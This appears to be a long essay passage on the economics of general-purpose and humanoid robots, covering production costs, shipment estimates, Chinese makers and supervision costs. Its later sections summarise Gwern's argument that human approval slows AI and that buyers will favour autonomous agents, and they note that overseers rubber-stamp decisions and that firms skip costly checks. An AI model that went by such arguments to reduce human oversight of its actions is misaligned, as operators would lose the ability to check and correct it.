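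Moravec proposed a more gradual route in 2003. Robot vacuum cleaners would lead to cleaning robots with arms, which would lead to larger machines with many functions. Sales at each stage would attract investment in the next, so nobody would have to pay for the universal robot all at once. But each stage has to be a good product in its own right, and a company that makes a profitable vacuum cleaner may decide to stop there.

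### What five million industrial robots show

Factories have so far bought robots mostly for specific jobs. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that the number of industrial robots in operation rose 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China, and IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* adds that 59% of the new robots went to handling and machine tending, and 16% to welding and soldering.

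But an industrial robot is less specialised than it looks. IFR (2026) uses an international standard that defines it as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that moves in three or more axes. The same model of arm can weld doors in one factory and stack sacks in another. Engineers make it special-purpose by adding a tool, a program, and equipment that holds each part in a known position. The arm's maker can spread its design cost over many industries, which already provides part of the benefit described in the first two premises. A buyer who starts with a standard arm also avoids much of the engineering that a machine designed from scratch would need. This lowers the break-even point for special-purpose equipment and makes the general robot less competitive.

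Mobile robots show a similar pattern. In 2008 Moravec counted about 10,000 commercial mobile robots at work worldwide. IFR reports that makers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. The two counts may use different definitions, but the market has clearly grown. Much of that growth came from machines that carry things, and relatively little came from general-purpose machines.

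For most of those decades nobody could buy a competent general robot, so this record is not a fair comparison of special and general robots. The arms have also left a lot of work to people. Even South Korea, one of the most automated countries, has only about one industrial robot for every eight manufacturing employees (1,220 per 10,000, according to IFR). Some of the remaining jobs probably change too often, or need too few machines, to justify the engineering. The break-even favours a general robot for those jobs, if it can do them.

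### Brooks's objection about touch

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) argues that humanoid robots can't learn dexterity, at least with current methods. Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades, and his company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of factory robots that he calls humanoids. He now works at Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, so he is an interested party too.

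Brooks argues that a humanoid robot needs hands about as good as a person's, because its makers promise that it will do existing manual jobs without any change to the workplace. Industrial robots still mostly use the parallel gripper, which has two fingers that open and close and dates from the 1960s. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work.

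He thinks touch is the larger problem. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could see just as well and still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

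Brooks says that Figure and Tesla intend to teach their humanoids mainly from video of people at work, which shows where the fingers go but not what they feel. Supporters of this method point to earlier successes at learning from huge amounts of data, such as speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks replies that each of these relied on ways of recording and encoding the data that engineers had already worked out, often for telephones, cameras or writing. Engineers have no comparable way to record touch and play it back. He also doubts that a system can learn dexterity by matching each sensor reading to an immediate movement, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

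In comments under the essay, one reader pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Another reader suggested that other sensors could replace touch. Brooks did not dispute this, but said he was criticizing the plan to rely on ordinary cameras alone. A third noted that sceptics had once thought a machine could not master language without experience of the things that words refer to. This objection is the most serious, because Brooks admits in the essay that language models surprised him in this way. But those models learned from the vast amount of text on the internet, and no comparable collection of data exists for touch.

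Figure's later home trials give each side some support. The robots did far better when their training included data on human behaviour, so such data can teach robots a lot. But one of the three jobs was folding towels, and Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had already explained why towels suit this kind of training. Folding them takes little force, the robot can see whether it has a good grip, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Buttoning a shirt or finding keys in a bag would test Brooks's claim better.

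A robot with clumsy hands could still move boxes and load machines, as humanoids already do in factory trials. It is unclear whether such work adds up to thousands of different tasks. Rose writes that 98.6% of all work requires more precise hands than conventional robots have, though he doesn't explain the figure. He and Brooks agree that a general robot needs good hands, but disagree about how soon it will have them.

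### Does a general robot need legs?

Moravec expected his universal robot to use wheels rather than legs. In 1991 he wrote that legs were better on complicated ground but used too much power. Each wheel would have its own long suspension, so the robot could climb stairs by lifting one wheel at a time. Hitachi had built a five-wheeled system in the 1980s that could do this.

Brooks's main worry about legs is safety. Today's full-size humanoids use powerful motors to correct their balance, and when a correction fails, heavy metal limbs can swing into whoever is nearby. Videos of people standing next to small humanoids are misleading about the danger of full-size ones, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass. It also falls from twice the height, so a fall releases about 16 times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size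 robot that is walking.

A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility, the maker of Digit, replied that factories can separate the robots from people, as they do with other industrial robots. The commenter expected that within 24 months a version would be able to work safely among staff. Separation solves the safety problem but weakens the fourth premise, because a robot behind a barrier no longer shares a human workplace. Brooks asks why the owner of such a space would not install a special-purpose machine instead.

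People also disagree about whether workplaces will stay as they are. UnHerd quotes a 2023 remark that real economic growth from AI comes "when you don't need to design for robots". Matvey Boguslavskiy, a hardware researcher whom UnHerd interviewed, expects many forms of robot to do different things. If arms, vehicles or four-legged machines turn out to be much more efficient than humanoid robots, companies will have a good reason to rebuild their workplaces around them.

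Companies have adapted their products and workplaces to suit machines before, when the savings were large enough. Brooks notes that packaging and suction grippers developed together, and soft parcels are now easier to pick up by suction than by any other method. But Moravec describes driverless carts that followed wires under a factory's concrete floor. The wires cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install and limited the carts to set routes, so the carts made sense only in large factories that rarely changed.

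Whether it is worth adapting a building for wheeled robots therefore depends on how many robots will work there. If wheels save $10,000 per robot, a warehouse with 50 robots can spend up to $500,000 on ramps and wider aisles without losing money. A household with one robot can spend only $10,000, which would rarely be enough to remove a staircase. The argument for human form is strongest in homes and small businesses and weakest in new factories, especially in the fully automated economy that Binder describes, where new factories would have few workers to design for.

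Brooks expects plenty of "humanoids" within 15 years, but with wheels for feet, one to three arms, and often simple grippers for hands. He thinks people will keep using the name for robots that look less and less like people and do specialised jobs. Two of the recent factory humanoids partly fit his description, since the robot Siemens tested and BMW's AEON both have wheels.

### General software in special bodies

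Brooks quotes Figure's chief executive describing a choice between millions of types of robot that each do one task and one humanoid that does millions of tasks. This leaves out a third possibility, in which the same general software controls many different bodies. A company could use one AI model to run a welding arm, a forklift and a wheeled robot with two grippers, even though each machine would suit only a narrow range of tasks.

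Better software could help either kind of robot. It could make a humanoid faster and cheaper to train, raising its relative productivity. But IFR expects easier programming and better machine vision to make industrial robots cheaper to install and useful for more tasks. In the break-even example, if AI cuts the engineering cost for each special task from $5 million to $1 million, the special machine breaks even at 45 units instead of 227. A very capable AI might design special machines even more cheaply, in which case progress in AI would not necessarily favour general-purpose robots.

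The humanoid makers' best reply is that a human shape gives robots more usable training data. Figure says its robots can learn directly from everyday video of humans because they see and move much as people do. A forklift can't learn to lift a pallet by copying a person's arms. If this advantage is large, a human shape could be worth paying for even where wheels and grippers would do the job better, at least until developers have enough data from other kinds of robot.

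## Mass production: costs, output and buyers

As a maker produces more robots, each one costs less to build. Workers make fewer mistakes, engineers simplify the design, and suppliers charge less for large orders. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described this effect in aircraft production in 1936. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative output doubles.

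### From $60,000 to $20,000

Cost after n units = C × (n / N)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − learning rate)

Suppose a humanoid costs $60,000 to build once the industry has made 10,000 of them. At a 20% learning rate, the unit cost falls by 20% each time the total number built doubles, to $48,000 at 20,000 units and $38,400 at 40,000. It reaches $20,000 after almost five doublings, at about 300,000 units. At a 15% learning rate, reaching $20,000 takes nearly seven doublings, or about 1.1 million units.

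The last column of the table assumes that buyers will pay only $20,000 from the start, so makers lose money on every robot until the cost of making one falls to that price.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Cumulative units when cost reaches $20,000 | Makers' losses until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4 | 13.8 million | $49 billion |
| 15% | 6.8 | 1.1 million | $6.1 billion |
| 20% | 4.9 | 300,000 | $2.2 billion |
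| 25% | 3.8 | 140,000 | $1.2 billion |

*From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, forecasts that makers will ship more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, up from over 18,000 in 2025. At a steady growth rate, cumulative shipments would pass 300,000 in early 2029 and 1.1 million in early 2031. But the forecast may depend on falling costs. Rival firms also keep some of what they learn to themselves, so costs for a maker with a tenth of the market may fall more slowly than the industry total suggests.

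Making more humanoids may do little to cut the cost of parts they share with other products. Guo Tao, a researcher at a Chinese consultancy, told ECNS (2026) that more than half of a humanoid's core components, including motors and gears, can come from the suppliers of electric cars. Robot makers benefit at once from those suppliers' years of practice, but a few hundred thousand robots add little to the suppliers' total output. If half of the $60,000 in the example paid for such parts and their cost stayed the same, the robot could never cost less than $30,000.

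### Unitree's falling prices

Unitree had to publish its prices and costs before listing its shares in Shanghai in August 2026. ECNS reports, citing the company's prospectus, that the average price of its humanoids fell by 72% in about two years, while the average production cost fell by only 15%. The gross margins in the table (the share of the price left after production costs) come from 郑 (2026), *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, an account of Unitree's presentation to investors.

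| Unitree humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, yuan | 593,000 | 260,000 | 167,000 (first three quarters) |
| Average production cost, yuan | 73,200 | about 80,000 (price × cost share) | 62,200 (first three quarters) |
| Gross margin | 87.67% | 69.26% | 63.18% (full year) |

The prices and costs appear to cover the same robots. A margin of 87.67% on a price of 593,000 yuan leaves a cost of about 73,100 yuan, almost exactly the reported figure, and the 2025 numbers also agree closely. In dollars, the price fell from about $87,000 to $25,000 and the cost from about $10,800 to $9,200.

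The price fell by 426,000 yuan and the cost by 11,000, so cheaper production accounts for less than 3% of the drop. Nearly all of the rest came out of Unitree's gross profit, which shrank from about 520,000 yuan per robot to 105,000. Unitree was selling different robots by 2025, so the 72% fall in the average price does not mean that it cut the price of any one model by that much. According to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*, the company released the full-size H1 in August 2023, the smaller G1 in May 2024 at a starting price of 85,000 yuan, and the R1 in 2025 at 29,900 yuan. If one robot in six had sold at the 2023 average price and the rest had been basic G1s, the average would have been about 170,000 yuan without a price cut on any model. Outsiders cannot separate the effect of cheaper models from the effect of thinner margins on each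 model unless Unitree publishes sales by model.

The 2023 average is also a weak starting point. Humanoids brought in only 1.88% of Unitree's revenue that year, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026), so the average may reflect a few early buyers who were willing to pay a lot.

These figures do not establish a learning rate either. If costs fell 15% with each doubling of output, one doubling would account for Unitree's whole two-year fall in costs, yet its output must have doubled several times. The shift from the H1 to the G1, which costs less to build, should also have lowered the average cost even without any learning. But newer robots may contain better parts, which would hide some of the savings.

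Unitree's four-legged robots, which it has made for longer, are a better example of falling production costs. Their average price fell 15.8% to 27,200 yuan in the first nine months of 2025, according to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*. Over the full year, their gross margin rose from 51.65% to 56.72%. Together, these changes imply that the cost per robot fell by about a quarter, although a shift towards cheaper models could also explain part of the drop.

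Other makers have also lowered their prices. Leju's Kuavo, the humanoid that loads bearings at ZhaoFeng, sold for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025, nearly 26% less than the year before, according to ECNS. Noetix Robotics sells its small Bumi for 9,998 yuan, or about $1,500, and Astribot's industrial T1 starts at 89,900 yuan.

Unitree's humanoids already cost less than $10,000 to build on average, under half the $20,000 used in the worked example. But a robot that is cheap to build is not necessarily useful in a warehouse, and Agility's Digit still costs about $200,000.

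### How many humanoids did makers ship?

Estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 to more than 20,000 humanoid robots. The lowest is Omdia's. In January 2026, TechNode (2026) reported that shipments for 2025 were "expected to reach" about 13,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts robots at customers' sites. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026), written for Interact Analysis, gives the highest total. It counts production, which can include robots that a maker stores or uses itself.

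Estimates of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ just as widely. The lowest of three research firms' counts comes from Smart Analytics Global (SAG), a Californian firm, as reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) has a somewhat higher figure, and IDC's is higher still, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims a larger total for Chinese makers alone than any of these firms finds for the whole world, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

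| Who counted | What they counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | Shipments, world | about 13,000 | |
| Counterpoint | Installations in 2025, shipments in 2026, world | 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | Shipments, world | over 18,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| Interact Analysis | Production, world | over 20,000 | |
| SAG | Shipments, world | | 19,100 |
| GGII | Shipments, China | 14,400 | |
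| Chinese industry alliance | Shipments, Chinese makers | | over 30,000 |

Omdia's early estimate of 13,000 robots shipped worldwide is lower than the 14,400 for China alone that ECNS attributes to the data firm GGII. Omdia's figure was probably too low. It included 4,200 robots from Unitree, whereas Unitree's prospectus claims more than 5,500, and that correction alone raises the world total to about 14,300. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that the 14,400 were about 80% of worldwide shipments, which implies a world total of about 18,000, in line with IDC's figure.

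China's share also depends on whether it counts robots made by Chinese companies or robots that stay in China. Koetsier gives China 95% of the market in the first half of 2026, but TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), also citing IDC, reports a much lower share. The higher figure most likely includes exports. Wang found a similar gap for 2025, when Chinese companies made more than 90% of humanoids and customers in China received about 75%.

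The growth is not in doubt, because even SAG's low count for early 2026 is almost four times its count for the same months of 2025.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Chinese technology site IT之家 published the latest figures in December in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Counterpoint found that makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids from July to September, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000.

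Counterpoint had forecast shipments of more than 50,000 humanoid robots for the year. Makers would reach 50,000 by shipping 12,000 in the last quarter, fewer than they shipped in the third. To reach SAG's forecast of around 60,000, they would need to ship about 22,000 in the last quarter. The investment bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao (2026) in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. That forecast also looks achievable if it covers everything Chinese companies ship, including exports.

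GGII's forecast that Chinese output would pass 100,000, and possibly reach 200,000, does not fit Counterpoint's count. Even if every humanoid in that count were Chinese, makers would have to ship another 62,000 in three months to reach 100,000, almost four times what they shipped in the third quarter. GGII may count more kinds of machine, and it forecasts output rather than shipments. But if Chinese factories built 100,000 and shipped only half, the other half would be unsold stock.

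Some forecasters were too cautious. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce predicted China's output would slightly less than double in 2026. Double GGII's figure for 2025 is about 29,000 robots, and the industry had probably passed that by September.

### Targets and deliveries

AgiBot, the largest maker, is far behind its target. In July it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint credits it with 9,700 shipments in the first half and 28.8% of all shipments in the third quarter, which makes about 14,300 in the first nine months. AgiBot would have to ship nearly 26,000 in the last quarter to reach 40,000.

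AgiBot's production has also accelerated little. Its total output rose from 5,000 robots to 15,000 in the six months to June, and to 20,000 by September, a rate of about 1,700 a month in both periods. Zhan Kun, who runs the company's supply chain, told China Daily that the main obstacle to wider use was finding commercially viable jobs for the robots, not manufacturing capacity. He also mentioned chip supply.

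Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half and about 4,200 in the third quarter, by Counterpoint's count, so it had doubled its 2025 total by September. Its revenue grew more slowly, by 56% over the nine months. If humanoids still brought in 52% of revenue, as in 2025, the average price would now be about 84,000 yuan, roughly half the 2025 level. An automated analysis of Unitree's accounts, published on IT之家, puts its overall gross margin at 54%, nearly six points lower than a year earlier. The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports that quarterly revenue rose 70% but profit fell 17%, mainly because Unitree spent much more on research.

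UBTech raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series, its factory humanoids, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Counterpoint's market shares imply that UBTech shipped about 970 humanoids of all kinds in the first half and 3,200 in the third quarter. This increase made up more than half of the industry's growth compared with the average quarter in the first half. But Counterpoint attributes the increase partly to a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and guided tours, so the total is weak evidence of progress towards 5,000 factory robots.

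American makers ship far fewer. Elon Musk told Tesla's staff in March 2025 that the company hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. According to Omdia data reported by Fortune (2026), Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) gives 150 to 500 each for Tesla, Figure and Agility. Shipment counts may miss robots that Tesla keeps for itself, but Figure's deliveries were also far below the 12,000 a year it had announced as its factory's initial capacity.

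In December 2025, 1X agreed to offer companies owned by the investment firm EQT up to 10,000 of its NEO humanoids between 2026 and 2030. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that it planned a factory able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. 1X and Boston Dynamics each presumably shipped fewer than 650 robots in the first half of 2026, since neither was among Counterpoint's five largest makers and Leju, in fifth place, shipped 650.

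### Who buys them

IDC found that more than 85% of the humanoid robots in use in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection or guided tours. By Interact Analysis's stricter standard, only about 10% of the humanoids made that year, or about 2,000, went into real-world use, and most of the projects were small trials.

Factories bought a larger share in early 2026. Counterpoint estimates that 13% of shipments in the first half of the year went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Another 19% went to services such as guiding visitors, and more than 60% to entertainment, research and data production. Manufacturing, warehousing and logistics together received about 4,000 robots, while factories worldwide install about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in six months.

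SAG seems to contradict this, reporting that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same six months. But renting out a dancing robot for an opening ceremony is a commercial use, so SAG's figure may include much of what Counterpoint calls entertainment.

The main customers want different things:

- Universities and developers buy robots to experiment on. They are the core market for Unitree's G1 and for Booster Robotics, whose low prices and programmable robots have won repeat orders from institutions.
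- Entertainment companies buy or rent robots as an attraction. AgiBot's small X2 is common in China's rental market, and Counterpoint expects the Chimelong theme parks to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of 2026.
- Data-collection centres use robots to produce training data for other robots.
- Shops and pharmacies have begun to use robots for routine work. Galbot's pharmacy project with Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has moved from trials into daily operation.
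- Factories mostly run trials. In June, eight AgiBot robots loaded and moved parts around the clock for six days at a tablet factory in Nanchang.

AgiBot says that the first workstation in the factory trial took about four months to set up, but later copies took one to two weeks. This is encouraging for mass production because, if it holds elsewhere, engineering costs per robot would fall quickly when a customer orders many for the same task. A new task could still take months.

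### Subsidies and excess capacity

The Chinese government is promoting humanoids as a strategic industry, and Wang considers its support the main reason for the rapid expansion in 2025. Some of this support reaches makers as sales. NDTV's *China Slows Humanoid Robot IPO Rush As Hype Outruns Reality*, a Reuters report, cites a person close to investors who said that local governments could provide 80 to 90% of the initial investment in joint ventures. These ventures and data-collection centres have generated significant revenue for some robot companies. The same person estimated that valuations at some companies could drop by 60 to 70% without the revenue from the centres. Both figures come from one unnamed source, but sales to a customer that the maker helped set up are clearly weaker evidence of demand than sales to an independent buyer.

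In November 2025 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoids and that near-identical products could flood the market. According to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree’s volatile debut* (2026), the securities regulator was informally telling banks in September 2026 that humanoid companies would have to meet a higher standard before listing. They would need recurring revenue, and either shrinking losses or real innovation. One of Reuters' sources described listings as effectively frozen, while another said there was no formal ban. The regulator is concerned about valuations and the quality of revenue, so its guidance is only indirect evidence of too many factories.

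The sales figures are more direct evidence of excess capacity. China still has more than 140 humanoid makers, but the five largest companies shipped 86% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. That left about 3,100 robots for everyone else, or an average of fewer than 25 for each of the remaining Chinese makers, even if no foreign company shipped any. Most of these makers cannot gain much manufacturing experience at that rate.

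### Demand for work and demand for demonstrations

A theme park that pays for a robot guide is a real customer, but its purchase doesn't show that robots work more cheaply than people. Visitors may come because the guide is a robot, and they will tolerate its slowness. They may lose interest once every shopping centre has one. A factory doesn't benefit from novelty, so even a cheap robot has to work fast enough to lower the cost per human-equivalent hour.

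Repeat orders from unconnected factories would be better evidence of demand for robots' work, particularly if the factories paid full price after a trial, but there are few public examples. Wang found no large, long-running projects in 2025 that were justified on commercial grounds alone, and Counterpoint still described manufacturing and logistics as at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that quarter's growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places.

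Sales for shows and research can still help lower the cost of factory robots, because makers gain production experience whatever the buyer does with the machine. These sales could also cover some of the early losses in the Wright's law example. But a maker learns most about the product it is building, so building small dancing robots may do little to lower the cost of a full-size machine with strong arms and durable hands.

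Forecasters disagree about when factories will become the main buyers. Counterpoint predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027, but it reported that manufacturing and logistics made up only 18% of shipments in early 2026. The firm expects clearer growth in factories and logistics in the first half of 2027. Interact Analysis does not expect large-scale commercial use until after 2032, and forecasts more than 700,000 shipments for real-world work by 2035.

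Wang expects the first commercial uses to rely on remote control, in dangerous places and where wages differ greatly between regions. A worker in a low-wage region could operate a robot in a high-wage one. If the operator cost $5 an hour and the robot $7.75, as in the earlier worked example, a robot working at half human speed would cost $25.50 per human-equivalent hour, less than a local worker at $30. The firm would be buying robots so that it could employ cheaper workers, and the robots would use very little autonomy.

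## Independent agents, tools and conscious machines

When a worker in another country steers a robot, the worker makes the decisions, so the robot's buyer still pays for the worker's time. AI researchers would call such a robot a tool. They call a system an agent if it chooses and takes actions towards a goal by itself. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. A self-driving car that takes a passenger to the same destination is an agent, at least during the trip.

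The prediction of mass production depends on robots acting mostly as independent agents. A million robots under constant remote control would need a million operators on every shift, so they would add very little to the supply of labour.

### The case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that buyers will choose agents even if tools are safer. He is responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested that an advanced AI could work out the best action and explain it to a user instead of carrying it out. The user would keep most of the benefit and could reject a dangerous plan.

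Gwern's economic objection is that the user slows everything down. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only some steps get faster:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Here h is the share of the original time that the person takes, and s is how many times faster the machine becomes at the rest. Suppose a job takes an hour, including six minutes for a person to approve the result. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the job takes 11.4 minutes, and more than half of that is approval. Even an infinitely fast machine could only make the job ten times faster. Gwern's example is a trading program in which a person accounts for half of the delay. Unless that person's delay shrinks, the program can never run more than twice as fast, which would be ruinous against rivals that trade in microseconds.

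Delay matters much less in most physical work. The robot Siemens tested moved 60 containers an hour. If an employee had to approve every container and took five seconds each time, the robot would lose about 8% of its output and need five minutes of attention an hour. In theory, one person could approve the work of 12 such robots, but they would be making 720 decisions an hour and would probably stop looking closely. Gwern expects this too, because people check a tool less the more they trust it.

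Gwern adds that a person can make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, he says, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, including clicks on the wrong square. Chess favours the machine, though, because the rules never change and a program can practise millions of games. A factory robot can encounter a situation that its designers never imagined, and a person may be the only one who notices.

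Gwern also thinks that agents will become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next, whereas a tool learns from whatever people give it. An agent can also do anything a tool can by giving advice and taking no other action, provided it has learned when not to act. Language models are a partial counterexample, since they gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text. Gwern accepts that trial and error is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but considers it the least bad way to learn to control something.

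Gwern's last point is that customers want results. A traveller, for example, wants good directions only as a means of arriving. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that opposes building superhuman AI, also explains that developers are trying to make their systems more agent-like because users want it and it makes business sense. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

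### What autonomy is worth

The table shows only the supervision part of a robot's hourly cost, at a wage of $40 an hour.

| Robots per supervisor | Supervision per robot hour | Supervision per robot per year (4,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.00 | $160,000 |
| 10 | $4.00 | $16,000 |
| 100 | $0.40 | $1,600 |

If better software lets one supervisor oversee ten robots instead of one, the owner saves $144,000 a year on each robot, more than twice the $60,000 price in the worked example. Going from ten robots to a hundred saves another $14,400 per robot each year, and removing the supervisor altogether then saves at most $1,600 more. A buyer therefore has a strong reason to want robots that rarely need help, but little financial reason to remove the last supervisor.

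One person who looks after 100 robots has 36 seconds an hour for each. If a problem takes two minutes to fix, each robot can have only one every three hours and 20 minutes. A robot that handles 60 containers an hour must therefore succeed with 99.5% of them. With ten robots per supervisor, the required rate is only 95%. The robots at ZhaoFeng already seem to fail rarely enough for ten to share a supervisor, so current machines can probably achieve the first large saving, but the further saving from moving to 100 per supervisor would require considerably better ones.

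The calculation treats all failures as equally easy to fix. A supervisor with 100 robots can pick up a dropped box within two minutes, but can't stop a robot from dropping it on someone's foot. For dangerous work, the owner may keep more supervisors than repair time alone would justify.

### Help from a distance

Home robots are harder to supervise because each house usually has only one robot, and a supervisor in the house could do its work, such as folding laundry, instead. Remote operation solves this by letting one specialist help robots in many homes. Each robot can work alone until it has a problem.

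Weave, a San Francisco company, already uses remote workers to help its laundry-folding robots. *Import AI 447*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes the robots, which run on AI software from another company, Physical Intelligence. Weave reported that the software improved the quality and speed of folding and reduced how often its "remote specialists" had to intervene before the clothes looked presentable. The passage Clark quotes gives no figures, so it doesn't show what the remote help costs.

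A company with many robots can provide this help more cheaply than a small one. Suppose each robot needs a specialist 10% of the time, independently of the others. With one specialist for ten robots, two or more robots would need help at the same moment about 26% of the time. Three specialists would reduce shortages to about 1% of the time, but would cost $12 per robot hour. With 100 robots, 15 specialists would leave a shortage about 4% of the time and cost $6 per robot hour. Every household would also have to accept that a stranger may look through the robot's cameras.

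Military drones show how remote operation can go wrong on a large scale. Gwern writes that the United States Air Force found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones. He also sees signs that their workload was leading them to approve decisions without scrutiny. A robot company could face the same shortage if its sales grow faster than its software improves.

Remote operation can also become less necessary over time, because each intervention produces a recording of how a person solved a problem the robot could not. If the company can train its software on those recordings, the robots gradually learn to work without the specialists. Whether this happens fast enough depends on how varied the problems are. A robot that only folds laundry will meet the same difficulties repeatedly, but one that does every household chore may keep meeting new ones.

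### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputed the assumption that very capable AI has to be a general agent. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a part. Some would develop new services. Together, the services could do almost any job, although none would have broad goals of its own.

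A warehouse could move its parcels without a machine that understands the whole business. One service would identify a parcel, another would plan how to grip it, and a third would schedule the lorries. Each would produce a definite output and then stop, and the services could run on many kinds of robot.

The difficulty is in coordinating the services. If an employee decides what each one does next, the firm is paying for attention again and the delays that Gwern describes return, but if software decides, it looks a lot like an agent. Drexler would answer that coordination can be a bounded task too. Software that schedules today's lorries needs a goal for today, but it doesn't need to plan for next year or acquire more computers. This is plausible for a warehouse but less so for running a company, where much of the work is deciding what to do next.

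A supply of good services also doesn't stop anyone from building agents. A contributor to the online discussion *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that people who had built well-behaved AI could probably use the same methods to build badly behaved agents, whether or not they had used tools as components. The contributor quotes Drexler as saying he did not mean to dismiss concerns about agents, whose importance is "assumed, not debated". Drexler's claim is therefore compatible with some firms buying agents, and mainly undermines the idea that firms have no alternative to them.

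### When checking costs more than doing

Bounded services have another attraction for a buyer, which is that their results are often easy to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on what an economy can gain from AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) They compare two costs:

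Cost to automate = complexity of the task / [computing power × (public knowledge + private knowledge)]

Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result shows whether the work was right / expert's experience

If computing power doubles, the cost to automate halves, but the cost to verify stays the same. More experienced experts can judge the work sooner, without waiting for the result, but they also earn more. If one expert works twice as fast as another and charges three times as much per hour, verification costs 50% more.

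Suppose a person does a job for $100, an AI system does it for $20, and an expert checks the AI's work for $30. Using the AI cuts the firm's cost from $100 to $50. If the AI's price drops to $2, the total falls only to $32, and it can't go below $30 unless checking gets cheaper. A similar limit applies to debugging. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 does an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10. If a programmer who earns $50 an hour needs six minutes to review the result, the review adds $5. If the AI's price fell 13-fold in a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, the debugging would cost less than $1, but the review would still cost $5.

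Catalini and colleagues say automation pays when it costs less than a human's wage, and verification is affordable when it costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. This gives four kinds of work:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe Industrial Zone" | "Runaway Risk Zone" |
| **Expensive to automate** | "Human Artisan Zone" | "Pure Tacit Zone" |

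The first popular AI products made chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. A lot of robot work, such as folding towels, is just as easy to judge. But a bolt that a robot has tightened badly may hold for two years before it fails, and by then the robot may have tightened thousands more.

The danger is greatest where AI is cheap and checking is expensive, because a firm can profit by skipping the check. Suppose that one job in 100 contains an error that does $5,000 of damage, and that the firm bears a fifth of the damage. The expected damage is $50 per job, of which the firm pays $10. A perfect check costs $30. Skipping it saves the firm $20 per job, but leaves the firm and everyone else $20 worse off in total. So expensive checking doesn't necessarily prevent mass production, and it may lead firms to sell machines whose work nobody has checked properly.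 How much it restrains them depends largely on who pays for accidents.

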